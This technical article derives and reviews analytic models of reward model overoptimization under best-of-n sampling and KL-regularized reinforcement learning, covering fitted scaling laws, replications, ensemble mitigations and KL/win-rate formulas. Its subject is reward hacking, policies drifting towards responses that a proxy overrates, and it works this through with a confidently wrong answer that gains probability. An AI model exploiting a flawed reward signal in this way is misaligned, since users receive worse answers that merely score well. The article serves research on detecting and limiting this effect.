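# How true reward changes with optimization strength: analytic models of best-of-n sampling and KL-regularized reinforcement learning

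## The quantities that the models relate

After a language model has learned to imitate text, developers usually adjust it before release so that its responses score well on some measure of quality. Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so the measure is usually a reward model, a second network that has learned from human comparisons between pairs of responses to output a score for any new response. Reward models make mistakes, and the harder developers optimize against one, the larger the share of resulting responses that it overrates. The quality that people care about often rises for a while and then falls, even as the score keeps rising. Researchers call this decline overoptimization. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

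Several groups have tried to derive the shape of that rise and fall mathematically. Their models relate true reward to how hard the developer has optimized.

A policy assigns a probability to every response a model could give to a prompt. The reference policy, π₀, is the language model before optimization. The proxy reward, U, is the score that the developer optimizes, and the gold reward, V, is the score that counts as true. Their difference, X = U − V, is the error. Nobody observes true reward directly, so experiments use a stand-in. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how gold reward rises and then falls as optimization increases, and fitted curves to the results. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgment and trained smaller proxy models on its labels. As they acknowledge, this setup leaves out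 any gap between the labels and what people want.

Best-of-n, the simplest way to optimize, draws n responses from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. Suppose the only possible responses to a prompt are a refusal, a short correct answer, and a long, authoritative answer that is wrong. The reference policy gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Gold reward is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the other two. The proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 2, so the error is 2 for the wrong answer and 0 for the other two.

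Best-of-n returns the refusal only if all n draws are refusals, which has probability 0.5ⁿ. It returns one of the two lower-scoring responses if no draw is the wrong answer, which has probability 0.9ⁿ. Subtracting the first probability from the second gives the probability that it returns the correct answer, 0.9ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ. It returns the wrong answer with probability 1 − 0.9ⁿ. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proves the same subtraction rule for any finite set of responses with distinct scores.

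| n | Refusal | Correct | Wrong | Mean proxy reward | Mean gold reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.100 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.560 | 0.190 | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.604 | 0.271 | 1.15 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.594 | 0.344 | 1.28 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| 8 | 0.004 | 0.427 | 0.570 | 1.57 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 0.000 | 0.185 | 0.815 | 1.81 | 0.19 | 1.57 |

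Gold reward peaks at n = 3. By n = 16, it is less than half the gold reward of a single draw from the reference policy.

The last column is the KL divergence of the optimized policy π from the reference policy, the expected log ratio of their probabilities:

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) ln( π(y) / π₀(y) ), summed over responses y.

For n = 3, the three terms of the KL divergence are 0.125 ln(0.125/0.5), 0.604 ln(0.604/0.4) and 0.271 ln(0.271/0.1), which give −0.173 + 0.249 + 0.270 = 0.346 nats, the nat being the unit for natural logarithms. For comparison, a policy that always gave the wrong answer, which the reference policy gives one time in ten, would have a KL divergence of ln 10 = 2.3 nats from the reference policy. Many formulas are simpler in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence. Instead of mean reward, some papers report the win rate, the probability that a response from the optimized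 policy scores higher than a fresh one from the reference policy.

Reinforcement learning changes the weights of the model, where best-of-n only filters its output. The standard objective rewards a high proxy score and charges for distance from the reference policy:

maximize E_π[U] − (1/λ) KL(π‖π₀).

A large λ means a weak penalty. The exact maximizer multiplies each reference probability by exp(λU) and rescales the results to sum to 1, which is called exponential tilting. In the three-response case with λ = 1, the products are 0.5, 1.087 and 0.739, and rescaling gives probabilities of 0.215, 0.467 and 0.318. This policy has a mean proxy reward of 1.10, a divergence of 0.26 nats, and an objective value of 0.84. The objective is about 0.80 for both best-of-2 and best-of-3, and 0.60 for the unoptimized policy.

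### Samples, nats and compute

The number of samples, n, measures optimization strength in best-of-n, but a trained policy has no equivalent number. Most comparisons therefore use KL divergence from the initial policy as the horizontal axis, since it is defined for both methods. For best-of-n, this divergence is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, and the bound is nearly exact when every individual response has low probability. For a trained policy, researchers have to estimate the divergence from samples. Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty it grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

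Neither number measures compute. The same experimenters ran best-of-n up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and then up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, so sixty times as many samples added about four nats. Extra samples can also add almost no divergence. Beirami and colleagues work out the case of two equally likely responses, where the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n becomes.

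Best-of-n and training also use compute at different times. Best-of-n generates n responses for every answer, whereas a trained model needs compute for training but then generates only one response per answer. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, fine-tune a model to imitate its own best-of-n output. A perfect imitation would have the same policy and divergence as best-of-n, with one nth as many samples per answer. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, accordingly lists training compute, data and KL as the budgets for changing weights, and samples and ranking effort as the budgets for selection. Wahi also points out that best-of-n can only return a response that the reference policy has just produced. A response with reference probability one in a million has about one chance in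 a thousand of appearing in a pool of 1,000, while training could in principle make it common.

KL divergence is also an imperfect measure for comparing methods because changes to a policy that are unrelated to reward can still increase it. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL should not be used to compare the amount of optimization between different algorithms. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch found that their KL estimates did not reflect large differences in response length between policies. Within a single method, KL divergence is still a good measure of optimization.

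### Averaging gold reward over the selected scores

Most of the models rest on one short argument. Let m(u) be the expected gold reward among reference-policy responses whose proxy score is u. Suppose a method multiplies the probability of each response by a factor that depends only on its proxy score, so that π(y) = w(U(y)) π₀(y), where w averages to 1 under the reference policy. Write E₀ for an expectation under the reference policy. Then

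E_π[V] = E₀[w(U) V] = E₀[w(U) m(U)] = E_π[m(U)].

The first step rewrites the expectation under the new policy as a weighted expectation under the old one. The second step groups responses by score. Because w is constant within a group, we can replace V with the group's average gold reward, m(u). The third step uses the weights to convert the result back to an expectation under the new policy. Expected gold reward is therefore the average of m(u) over the scores that the method selects. In the three-response case, m(0) = 0, m(1) = 1 and m(2) = 0, so the average is the probability of selecting a score of 1, as the table shows.

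Best-of-n and exponential tilting both multiply the reference policy by a weight that never decreases as the reward u increases. For tilting, the weight is exp(λu), up to a constant. For best-of-n without ties, it is n times the (n − 1)th power of the share of reference responses that score below u. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch define the general class of policies proportional to the reference policy times a non-decreasing function of reward, and place most alignment methods in it.

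A model of this kind assumes a distribution of proxy scores under the reference policy and a shape for m(u). The distribution determines how quickly selection reaches high scores. Extreme scores are at least exponentially rare under a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal, and more common than any exponential allows under a heavy-tailed one. The optimization method sets the weights, which also affect the gold reward. In the three-response case, the tilted policy at λ ≈ 1.08 and best-of-3 have the same mean proxy reward, 1.15, but the tilted policy's gold reward is 0.46 and best-of-3's is 0.60, because the tilted policy gives more probability to both refusals and wrong answers.

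*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves the best-of-n version with scores replaced by their ranks among responses to the same prompt. Ranks are the right scale for best-of-n because it returns the same response after any order-preserving change to the scores. This is not true of tilting, where doubling every score is equivalent to doubling λ and a nonlinear change alters the whole family of tilted policies. A score of 2 may be outstanding on one prompt and mediocre on another, so one averages the curves for different prompts at equal rank rather than equal score.

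The models mostly assume one of three shapes for m(u). As an illustration, if proxy scores follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, the best of n scores averages 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. Each shape then gives the following curve for expected gold reward.

| Shape of m(u) | Formula | n = 1 | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | u/2 | 0.50 | 1.46 | 2.59 | 3.74 |
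| Flattening | 1 − exp(−u) | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Rising, then falling | u − u²/8 | 0.75 | 1.66 | 1.62 | 0.28 |

If m(u) is a straight line, a + bu, its average is a + b E_π[U] whatever the weights. Average gold reward then changes by b times as much as average proxy reward, so with b positive it cannot fall while proxy reward rises. Gao and colleagues derive such a line, with b between 0 and 1, for normally distributed gold reward plus independent normal noise. They observed gold reward declining, and infer that this kind of noise cannot fully explain their results. Even with a straight m(u), gold reward levels off if the proxy has a maximum score, because proxy reward does too.

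If m(u) flattens without decreasing, true reward plateaus. Under best-of-n, it never then declines, because raising n shifts probability towards higher scores, which are never worse on average. The theorem in *Whether or Where?* gives the same result for every non-decreasing m(u).

Only the third shape yields overoptimization. Here m(u) peaks at u = 4 with a value of 2, and expected gold reward peaks near n = 30, where the best score averages 4. Expected gold reward reaches only about 1.80 there because the selected scores vary around u = 4. The same theorem implies that a single-peaked m(u) gives a best-of-n curve with at most one peak. That peak can be at n = 1, in which case any selection lowers expected gold reward.

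*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) lists four possible curves: steady improvement, a rise and then a fall, a fall and then a rise, and immediate decline. Its theorem, as worded, allows no others for any bounded gold reward, but a counterexample exists. Let gold reward be 0 for the bottom half of responses by proxy score, 1 from there to the 90th percentile, 0 from there to the 99th, and 1 above that. The expected gold reward of best-of-n is then 0.9ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ + 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which rises from 0.41 at n = 1 to 0.63 at n = 3, falls to 0.29 at n = 25, and rises again to 0.99 at n = 500. The list is complete when m(u) changes direction at most once. *Whether or Where?* states the general result that the best-of-n curve has no more turning points than m(u).

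### When the averaging fails

The argument requires that the distribution of responses at each score stay the same as under the reference policy. Best-of-n meets this condition because it selects responses by score alone and breaks ties at random. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, states the condition formally as the requirement that a single random rule, applied to the score alone, recover the distribution of responses under both the reference policy and best-of-n. The exact maximizer of the KL-penalized objective also meets the condition, but a network trained toward that maximizer for a finite number of gradient steps may not.

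Gold reward can fall sharply when a trained policy shifts probability between answers with the same proxy score. In the three-response case, suppose we split the correct answer into two answers that each have reference probability 0.2 and proxy score 1, but one is excellent (gold reward 2) and the other is useless (gold reward 0). Then m(1) is still 1, and best-of-3 still has a mean gold reward of 0.60. A trained policy might give the pair the same total probability as best-of-3, 0.604, but put nine tenths of it on the useless answer. Mean proxy reward would stay the same, but gold reward would drop to 0.12 and the divergence would rise from 0.35 to 0.57 nats.

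Two studies found such shifts in training with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each response with others sampled for the same prompt. He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, trained a model to write formal proofs, with reward 1 for a proof that a checker accepts and 0 otherwise. For the first 800 training problems, they compared the probability of each correct proof before and after training. GRPO tended to raise the probability of proofs that were already likely and almost never raised that of the rarest ones, although all had earned the same reward. They attribute this to biases of the optimizer, since the objective does not favour likely proofs. Park, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCo*, found the same pattern on competition mathematics, where a GRPO-trained model's correct answers clustered among those to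 which the base model already gave high probability.

Both studies show that training changes the mix of responses at a fixed score. This drift did not move gold reward away from m(u), because every correct response in these studies has the same gold reward. In other settings, it could make a prediction from m(u) too high or too low, depending on how gold reward varies among responses with the same score. A pass-or-fail checker cannot measure that variation.

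The averaging formula can fail even though learned reward models rarely give two responses exactly the same score. The smooth m(u) in a usable model is an average of gold reward over a narrow band of scores, and training can shift probability within that band. If every response to a prompt has its own score, the formula does hold for any policy when m(u) is the gold reward of the one response that scores u. But that m(u) is as jagged as the gold reward itself, so it is useless for prediction.

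We cannot tell from measured curves alone how much of this happens. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold against proxy reward, best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked broadly alike, except that reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between the two rewards and later peaked at a higher gold reward. A changed mix at fixed scores could produce that difference, but so could different weights over an unchanged m(u), as the 0.46 and 0.60 at equal proxy reward show.

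## The measured curves that the models try to explain

Most later theory starts from the curves that Gao and colleagues measured in 2022. They used language models from the GPT-3 series and first trained each policy to imitate human-written answers to instructions. The policy in the main experiments has 1.2 billion parameters. They used the 6-billion-parameter gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, each pair to the same prompt, always marking the response with the higher gold score as better. They held back 10% of these comparisons for validation and trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They also trained two smaller proxies, but dropped them because their accuracy was close to chance.

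Reward scores have no natural zero, so the scores of every reward model were shifted to give the reference policy an average of 0. The gold scores were also scaled to a variance of 1, so a gold reward of 1 is one standard deviation above the reference policy's average.

These curves are averages over many prompts, and the results for a single prompt can look quite different. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 returned "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 returned a remark about tornadoes, which scored −0.34. Best-of-30,000 returned a description of a pothole, which scored 0.55, higher than the correct answer.

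### Two fitted formulas

Let R(d) be the average gold reward at distance d, the square root of the KL divergence. The fitted formulas are

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d).

The coefficients α and β are positive constants, fitted separately for each method and proxy. In both formulas, α drives the gain and β the eventual loss. Gao and colleagues tried various forms on their measured curves and kept the ones that fitted and extrapolated best, rather than deriving them from a theory. The paper's first author, leogao, wrote in a forum post about it that the team suspected deeper theoretical reasons behind the forms.

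The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero, which is at d = α/(2β). Its height there is α/(2β) × α/2 = α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, which is zero when log d = α/β − 1. The bracketed factor in the formula then equals β, so the peak height is βd. The coefficients in the last two rows of the table are invented for illustration.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
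|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | α/(2β) | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Height of the peak | α²/(4β) | β exp(α/β − 1) |
| Distance d at which the whole gain is lost | α/β | exp(α/β) |
| Example: peak | α = 1, β = 0.2: 1.25 at 6.25 nats | α = 1, β = 0.4: 1.79 at 20 nats |
| Example: whole gain lost | 25 nats | 148 nats |

The caption to the paper's plot of predicted maximum best-of-n scores mistakenly gives the maximum as α/(2β), which is the location of the peak. In the example, this formula gives 2.5, twice the true height.

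The example also shows why experimenters see so little of the decline under best-of-n. The method needs about 1,400 samples per prompt to reach the peak at 6.25 nats, but it would need about 200 billion to reach 25 nats, where the whole gain disappears.

### How well the formulas hold up

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when their data stopped at n = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000. They consider the formula's advance prediction accurate, though the extension only increases d from 2.4 to 3.2. They also tested the reinforcement learning formula by fitting the low-divergence part of each curve and extrapolating, but they had chosen that formula after seeing the full curves.

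A good fit over such a range is weak evidence about the cause of the curve. In the three-response case, where a proxy overrates one wrong answer, the best-of-n formula with α = 0.74 and β = 0.71 reproduces the change in gold reward to within about 0.03 at n = 2, 3, 4, 8 and 16, even though nothing in the example has a square root or a quadratic built into it. As n grows further, best-of-n ends up always returning the wrong answer, and gold reward falls to 0.40 below its starting value, whereas the formula predicts a loss of 0.51.

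The reinforcement learning formula also has a defect at small d. The gain per unit of distance, R/d = α − β log d, grows without limit as d approaches 0, so the slope at the origin is infinite. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gain per unit is 1.0 at d = 1, 1.9 at d = 0.1 and 2.8 at d = 0.01. Gao and colleagues note that the formula probably fails near the origin. They tried replacing log d with log(1 + d), which makes the slope at the origin equal to α, but this version extrapolated substantially worse. They also tried a power law, d(α − βd^γ), which needs a third coefficient, and the best fits had small values of γ.

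The logarithmic formula works because those values of γ are small. When γ is small, d^γ is close to 1 + γ log d, so the power law becomes approximately d((α − β) − βγ log d), which is the logarithmic formula with relabelled coefficients. Setting γ = 1 gives the best-of-n formula. The laws for the two methods therefore differ in form only in the exponent γ, which is fitted to data and which a theory would have to explain.

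Proxy scores were harder to model than gold scores. Plotted against d, they look almost straight, but under best-of-n they bend downwards slightly, enough that a straight line fitted badly. Applying the gold formulas to proxy scores gave much smaller values of β and extrapolations that were consistently too low. The averaging argument applies m(u) to the selected proxy scores, but the fitted laws relate gold reward directly to divergence and give no formula for those scores.

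### What moves the coefficients

Larger proxies have smaller β under both methods, so gold reward falls off more slowly. For best-of-n, both coefficients change smoothly and roughly logarithmically with the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same α for every proxy and let only β vary. These trends are regular enough for a developer to estimate the peak for a proxy size that nobody has trained yet. The trends with the amount of preference data were less regular.

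Such an estimate is much more sensitive to small errors for reinforcement learning, because the peak's location depends exponentially on α/β. In the invented example, lowering β by an eighth, from 0.4 to 0.35, moves the peak from 20 to 41 nats and raises it from 1.79 to 2.24. The same proportional cut for best-of-n moves the peak only from 6.25 to 8.2 nats. A small error in β can therefore change the predicted stopping point of a training run by a factor of two.

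A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold reward than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization, but gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence for both. In the formulas, the same peak location means the same ratio α/β, so a smaller gain means that both coefficients are smaller by the same factor. The gap between proxy and gold reward was also nearly the same for the two policies. The comparison covers only two policy sizes, so it is weak evidence for a general rule.

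Proxy reward grows roughly in proportion to d, and α is smaller than that growth rate. Gao and colleagues attribute the gap to noise in the proxy, since selection partly favours responses that the proxy overrates by chance. They attribute β mostly to responses unlike those on which the proxy was trained. For example, a proxy might learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. One commenter on the forum post doubted that the two effects separate so neatly. leogao replied that the noise covered by the paper's lemma on normal rewards can be separated cleanly, but agreed that the rest is "a bit blurry".

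### Retraining the reward model between rounds

Developers often collect fresh comparisons during training and fit a new reward model to them. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning formula to estimate the benefit. Suppose training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. Every round covers d/k and gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)). Adding up the k rounds gives

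R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

Retraining over k rounds adds βd log k to the gold reward, compared with a single round over the same distance d. In the example with α = 1 and β = 0.4, using four rounds instead of one to reach d = 4.48 raises the gold reward from 1.79 to 4.28. Retraining leaves the α term unchanged, so on their interpretation it does not reduce the effect of ordinary noise.

The derivation assumes that distances add up across rounds and that α and β are the same in every round. The first assumption has some support, since without a penalty d grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. The second requires each new reward model to be as reliable around the current policy as the original was around the reference policy, and the policy to have as much left to gain. In the comparison of policy sizes, the larger policy started out better and gained less. This is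 only weak evidence against the second assumption, because a larger model is not the same as a smaller one after several rounds of training.

Taken literally, the formula also implies that reward at a fixed distance grows without limit as the number of rounds increases, because log k is unbounded. This happens because the slope is infinite at the origin, so shorter rounds gain more reward per unit of distance. If each round followed d(α − βd) instead, the total would be d(α − βd/k), which never exceeds αd. Gao and colleagues recognize that their result can hold only up to some number of rounds, and they leave testing that limit and the two assumptions to later work.

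### Repeating the experiment with other models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the experiment with openly available models: a policy of 1.4 billion parameters, proxies of 7 million to 1.3 billion, and a gold model of 7 billion. They reproduced the general pattern, including its dependence on proxy size and data, but did not refit the coefficients. They ran best-of-n up to n = 12,500, or 8.4 nats, and found the decline hard to see until they flipped 25% of the preference labels, a rate chosen to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

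Proxies of the same size trained on the same data can still have different curves. Coste and colleagues trained five proxies that differed only in random seed. Under best-of-n, the proxy with the highest validation loss showed no overoptimization, while others with lower losses did. Gao and colleagues had guessed that two proxies with equal validation loss would hold up equally well under optimization, and found weak evidence for it. The five proxies' losses differed little, so the result does not rule out a broad relationship between loss and robustness, but it means that fitted coefficients describe an average over proxies and may be wrong for any particular one.

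They then combined the five proxies into an ensemble. Under best-of-n, the decline disappeared when they scored each response by the lowest of its five scores, or by the average minus a penalty for disagreement. The plain average still led to overoptimization when the labels were noisy. The ensembles also raised final gold reward by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm that both groups used, the lowest score and the penalized average reduced the decline, and adding a small KL penalty removed it.

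The PPO curves from the two groups may not share a horizontal scale. Coste and colleagues estimate KL by averaging half the square of the log ratio between the trained and reference policies, which is close to the true divergence only when the policies are similar. For example, if the trained policy produces only responses from a set that has probability e⁻¹⁰ under the reference policy, and keeps their relative probabilities, its divergence is 10 nats, but the estimator, applied to whole responses, gives 50. Values of α and β fitted on one scale would be wrong on the other.

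Two further replications used different model families. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports the same rise and fall under PPO, averaged over three seeds, with a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and ran best-of-n up to n = 8,192. They fitted the height of the peak against the number of preference comparisons but did not test the formula in d.

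### Fits without a reward model

Researchers have directly refit the reinforcement learning formula for direct alignment algorithms, which train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. These algorithms invert exponential tilting. If a policy is optimal for some reward, the log ratio of its probabilities to the reference policy's equals that reward, up to a scale factor and a per-prompt constant. Training adjusts the policy so that this implied reward is higher for the preferred response in each pair.

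In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using three direct alignment algorithms and seven strengths of KL penalty. In place of gold reward, they used the share of 256 test prompts on which GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset. This win rate rose and then fell as divergence increased. Many runs with a weak penalty peaked after a quarter of the training data. The smallest model declined almost at once, while the largest showed little or no decline under one of the algorithms, IPO.

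The formula d(α − β log d) fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n law, fitted about as well as the logarithmic formula. The data therefore support d over KL as the variable, but don't favour either formula in d. They could hardly distinguish the two, since a win rate near 50% on 256 prompts has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. Both formulas also fail at large enough d, where they give negative win rates.

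The cause of the decline is probably different here, because the policy is never optimized against the scores of a fixed proxy. Rafailov and colleagues point to the preference data, which leave much of the policy undetermined. Suppose the data contain two responses to a prompt, and annotators preferred each of them once. The loss used by direct preference optimization, the best known of these algorithms, depends only on the relative probability of those two responses. A policy that splits all its probability between them can therefore have the same low loss as one that gives nearly all of it to a third response that no annotator saw.

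## KL divergence and win rate of best-of-n

Gao and colleagues could calculate the KL divergence of best-of-n as log n − (n − 1)/n, without measuring it. The formula depends only on n, and not on the language model, the prompt or the reward model. Its derivation shows why these other factors don't matter, and under what conditions they do.

### The winner's quantile

Suppose that no two responses to a prompt have the same proxy score, and that each response is so unlikely that we can treat the scores as continuous. Let v be a response's quantile, the share of reference-policy responses that score below it. For a response drawn from the reference policy, v is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, however the scores are distributed.

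Best-of-n returns the draw with the highest quantile. That quantile is below v only if all n draws are below v, which has probability vⁿ. Differentiating gives the density of this highest quantile, n vⁿ⁻¹. Quantiles under the reference policy have density 1 everywhere, so best-of-n multiplies the probability of a response at quantile v by n vⁿ⁻¹. For n = 4, this factor is 4 at the top, 0.5 at the median and 0.004 at the tenth percentile.

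The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the winners:

KL = E[ln(n vⁿ⁻¹)] = ln n + (n − 1) E[ln v].

To find E[ln v], note that −ln v exceeds t exactly when v is below e⁻ᵗ, which for the winner has probability e⁻ⁿᵗ. So −ln v follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/n, and

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

A fresh response from the reference policy scores below a winner at quantile v with probability v. The win rate is therefore the winner's average quantile, the integral of v × n vⁿ⁻¹ from 0 to 1, which is n/(n + 1). Beirami and colleagues explain the result without calculus. Counting the n candidates and the fresh response, each of the n + 1 responses is equally likely to be the best, so the fresh response beats the winner with probability 1/(n + 1).

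| n | KL (nats) | d | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 66.7% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 80.0% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 94.1% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 99.0% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 99.90% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 99.998% |

Once n is large, each doubling of n adds about ln 2, or 0.69 nats, to the KL divergence and roughly halves the loss rate. Win rate is a poor scale for strong selection because it is already above 99% at n = 100.

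The formula goes back at least to Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), who stated it without a derivation in a footnote of *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They used it to compare best-of-n and PPO by KL divergence, and listed ten best-of-n policies ranging from 1.2 nats at n = 8 to 5.2 nats at n = 512. They sampled the summaries at temperature 0.7, which makes likely words more likely. The formula gives the divergence from the distribution being sampled, so these figures are measured from this sharpened distribution, not from the model at its ordinary temperature. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a 2022 post by Jacob Hilton and Leo Gao, later derived the formula and recommended best-of-n for studying overoptimization, partly because its mathematics is simple.

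### When responses are discrete or scores tie

When some responses are fairly likely, the formula is only an upper bound, and the proof by Beirami and colleagues shows where the excess comes from. A response with reference probability p occupies an interval of the quantile scale, from a to b = a + p. By the subtraction rule, best-of-n returns it with probability bⁿ − aⁿ, so the true multiplying factor is (bⁿ − aⁿ)/p, the average of n vⁿ⁻¹ over the interval. The continuous formula lets the factor vary inside the interval, as if best-of-n could favour the upper part of a response over its lower part. This variation adds divergence because x ln x is convex, so by Jensen's inequality its average over the interval is at least its value at the average factor.

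The win rate is also at most n/(n + 1) if a tie counts as half a win. How ties are counted matters when responses repeat. Gui and colleagues prove that n/(n + 1) always lies between the win rate with ties counted as losses and the win rate with ties counted as wins.

In Beirami and colleagues' example of two equally likely responses, best-of-n returns the worse one with probability 2⁻ⁿ. The exact KL divergence is ln 2 minus the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability 2⁻ⁿ. If a tie counts as half a win, the better response scores 0.75 on average against a fresh draw and the worse one scores 0.25, so the win rate is 0.75 − 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾.

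| n | Exact KL | Improved estimate | ln n − (n − 1)/n | Exact win rate | n/(n + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.131 | 0.179 | 0.193 | 0.625 | 0.667 |
| 4 | 0.459 | 0.499 | 0.636 | 0.719 | 0.800 |
| 10 | 0.685 | 0.687 | 1.403 | 0.750 | 0.909 |
| 100 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 3.615 | 0.750 | 0.990 |

Between n = 10 and n = 100, the formula's value rises by 2.2 nats while the policy hardly changes. If gold reward looked flat over such a range, it would be because best-of-n had no better responses left to find, and we could not use the curve to judge the quality of the proxy.

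The improved estimate comes from a compromise between the two calculations. Treat the highest-scoring response as a single block of probability ε at the top of the scale, and everything below it as continuous. Write q = (1 − ε)ⁿ for the probability that none of the n draws is the top response. Integrating up to 1 − ε and adding the block gives

q [ln n + (n − 1) ln(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n] + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/ε).

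This is a proven upper bound on the divergence and is tighter than the standard formula. However, ε is unknown in practice, because the best possible response may never have appeared in a sample. Beirami and colleagues therefore substitute the reference probability of the response that best-of-n returned, which a language model can compute, and average the result over many runs. They conjecture, but have not proved, that this average is also an upper bound. Tens of thousands of randomly generated cases produced no counterexample.

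The estimate can be noisy when a rare response has the top score. In one of their constructed cases, four responses share nearly all the probability and a fifth, the best, has probability 1 in 10,000. At n = 100, the exact divergence is about 1.4 nats, close to ln 4, because best-of-n mostly returns the best of the four common responses. As n passes 10,000, it usually returns the fifth, and the divergence climbs towards ln 10,000, or 9.2 nats. The formula rises smoothly throughout, so it misses both the plateau near 1.4 nats and the later climb. Where the divergence climbs, the estimate from a single run depends heavily on whether the rare response was sampled.

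The errors in both formulas depend on how often responses repeat. Beirami and colleagues prove that the KL formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability that two independent draws from the reference model are identical. If that probability is one in a million, the error is at most 0.02 nats at n = 100. At n = 1,000 the bound rises to 2 nats, but it is very loose. For L equally likely responses, expanding the exact expression gives an error of about (n/L)²/24 when n is well below L (this calculation is not in their paper). With a million equally likely responses and n = 1,000, that is less than a ten-millionth of a nat. The error in the win-rate formula is at most (n − 1)/2 times the same probability, so that formula stays accurate up to much larger n.

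The standard formula is reliable at ordinary values of n for open-ended answers of several sentences, but it fails on prompts with one obvious answer. Beirami and colleagues tried four instructions on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, and for "What is the capital of France?" the formula was already loose at n of about 20. They picked the prompts to illustrate the point. One of their two scores was the response's own likelihood, which makes the top response the most probable one and so widens the gap between the formula and the true KL divergence.

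Tied scores cause the same failure even when every response is unique. Suppose a checker passes half of the proofs that a model writes and gives all passing proofs the same score. Best-of-n can at most double the probability of each passing proof, so its divergence equals that of the two-response example and never exceeds ln 2. With a pass rate of p, the upper bound is ln(1/p). The improved estimate must be computed from the probability of the whole tied group. If it is computed from the tiny probability of an individual proof, it gives nearly the same value as the standard formula.

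When the formula overstates the divergence, published curves that pair it with a measured reward or win rate understate how well best-of-n performs at a given divergence. Correcting the divergence still does not put best-of-n above the ideal continuous curve. At n = 4, the two-response policy has a win rate of 71.9% at 0.459 nats, whereas the continuous formulas, with fractional n allowed, reach that win rate at 0.330 nats. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that no discrete reference policy can exceed the continuous curve.

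The bound also extends to blockwise best-of-n, which chooses among n continuations every few words instead of among n complete responses. The divergence is then at most the average number of blocks times (ln n − (n − 1)/n). With ten blocks and n = 4, this limit is 6.4 nats. Ordinary best-of-n needs about 1,600 samples to reach that divergence, whereas the blockwise method generates only four times the text of a single response.

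### Best-of-n as a tilt of the log quantile

The factor n vⁿ⁻¹ can also be written as n exp((n − 1) ln v). This has the form of exponential tilting, with ln v in place of the proxy reward and a tilt strength of λ = n − 1. For continuous scores the match is exact. Since exponential tilting maximizes reward minus a KL penalty, best-of-n is the exact maximizer of

E[ln v] − KL/(n − 1).

Therefore, no policy with the same KL divergence has a higher average log quantile than best-of-n, whose average is −1/n. For best-of-4, the average is −0.25 and the KL divergence is 0.636 nats.

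The logarithm penalizes low quantiles heavily. Moving a response from the 1st percentile to the 2nd raises ln v by as much as moving it from the median to the top. Best-of-n is thus the ideal policy for someone who mainly wants to avoid the worst responses. Best-of-2, for example, halves the probability of a response at the 25th percentile and cuts the probability of one at the 1st percentile by a factor of 50.

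In this description, n doesn't have to be a whole number. A tilt of strength 0.5 corresponds to n = 1.5, which defines a valid policy even though no one can draw 1.5 samples. Beirami and colleagues use fractional values of n to draw continuous curves, and these values also help when training a model to imitate best-of-n.

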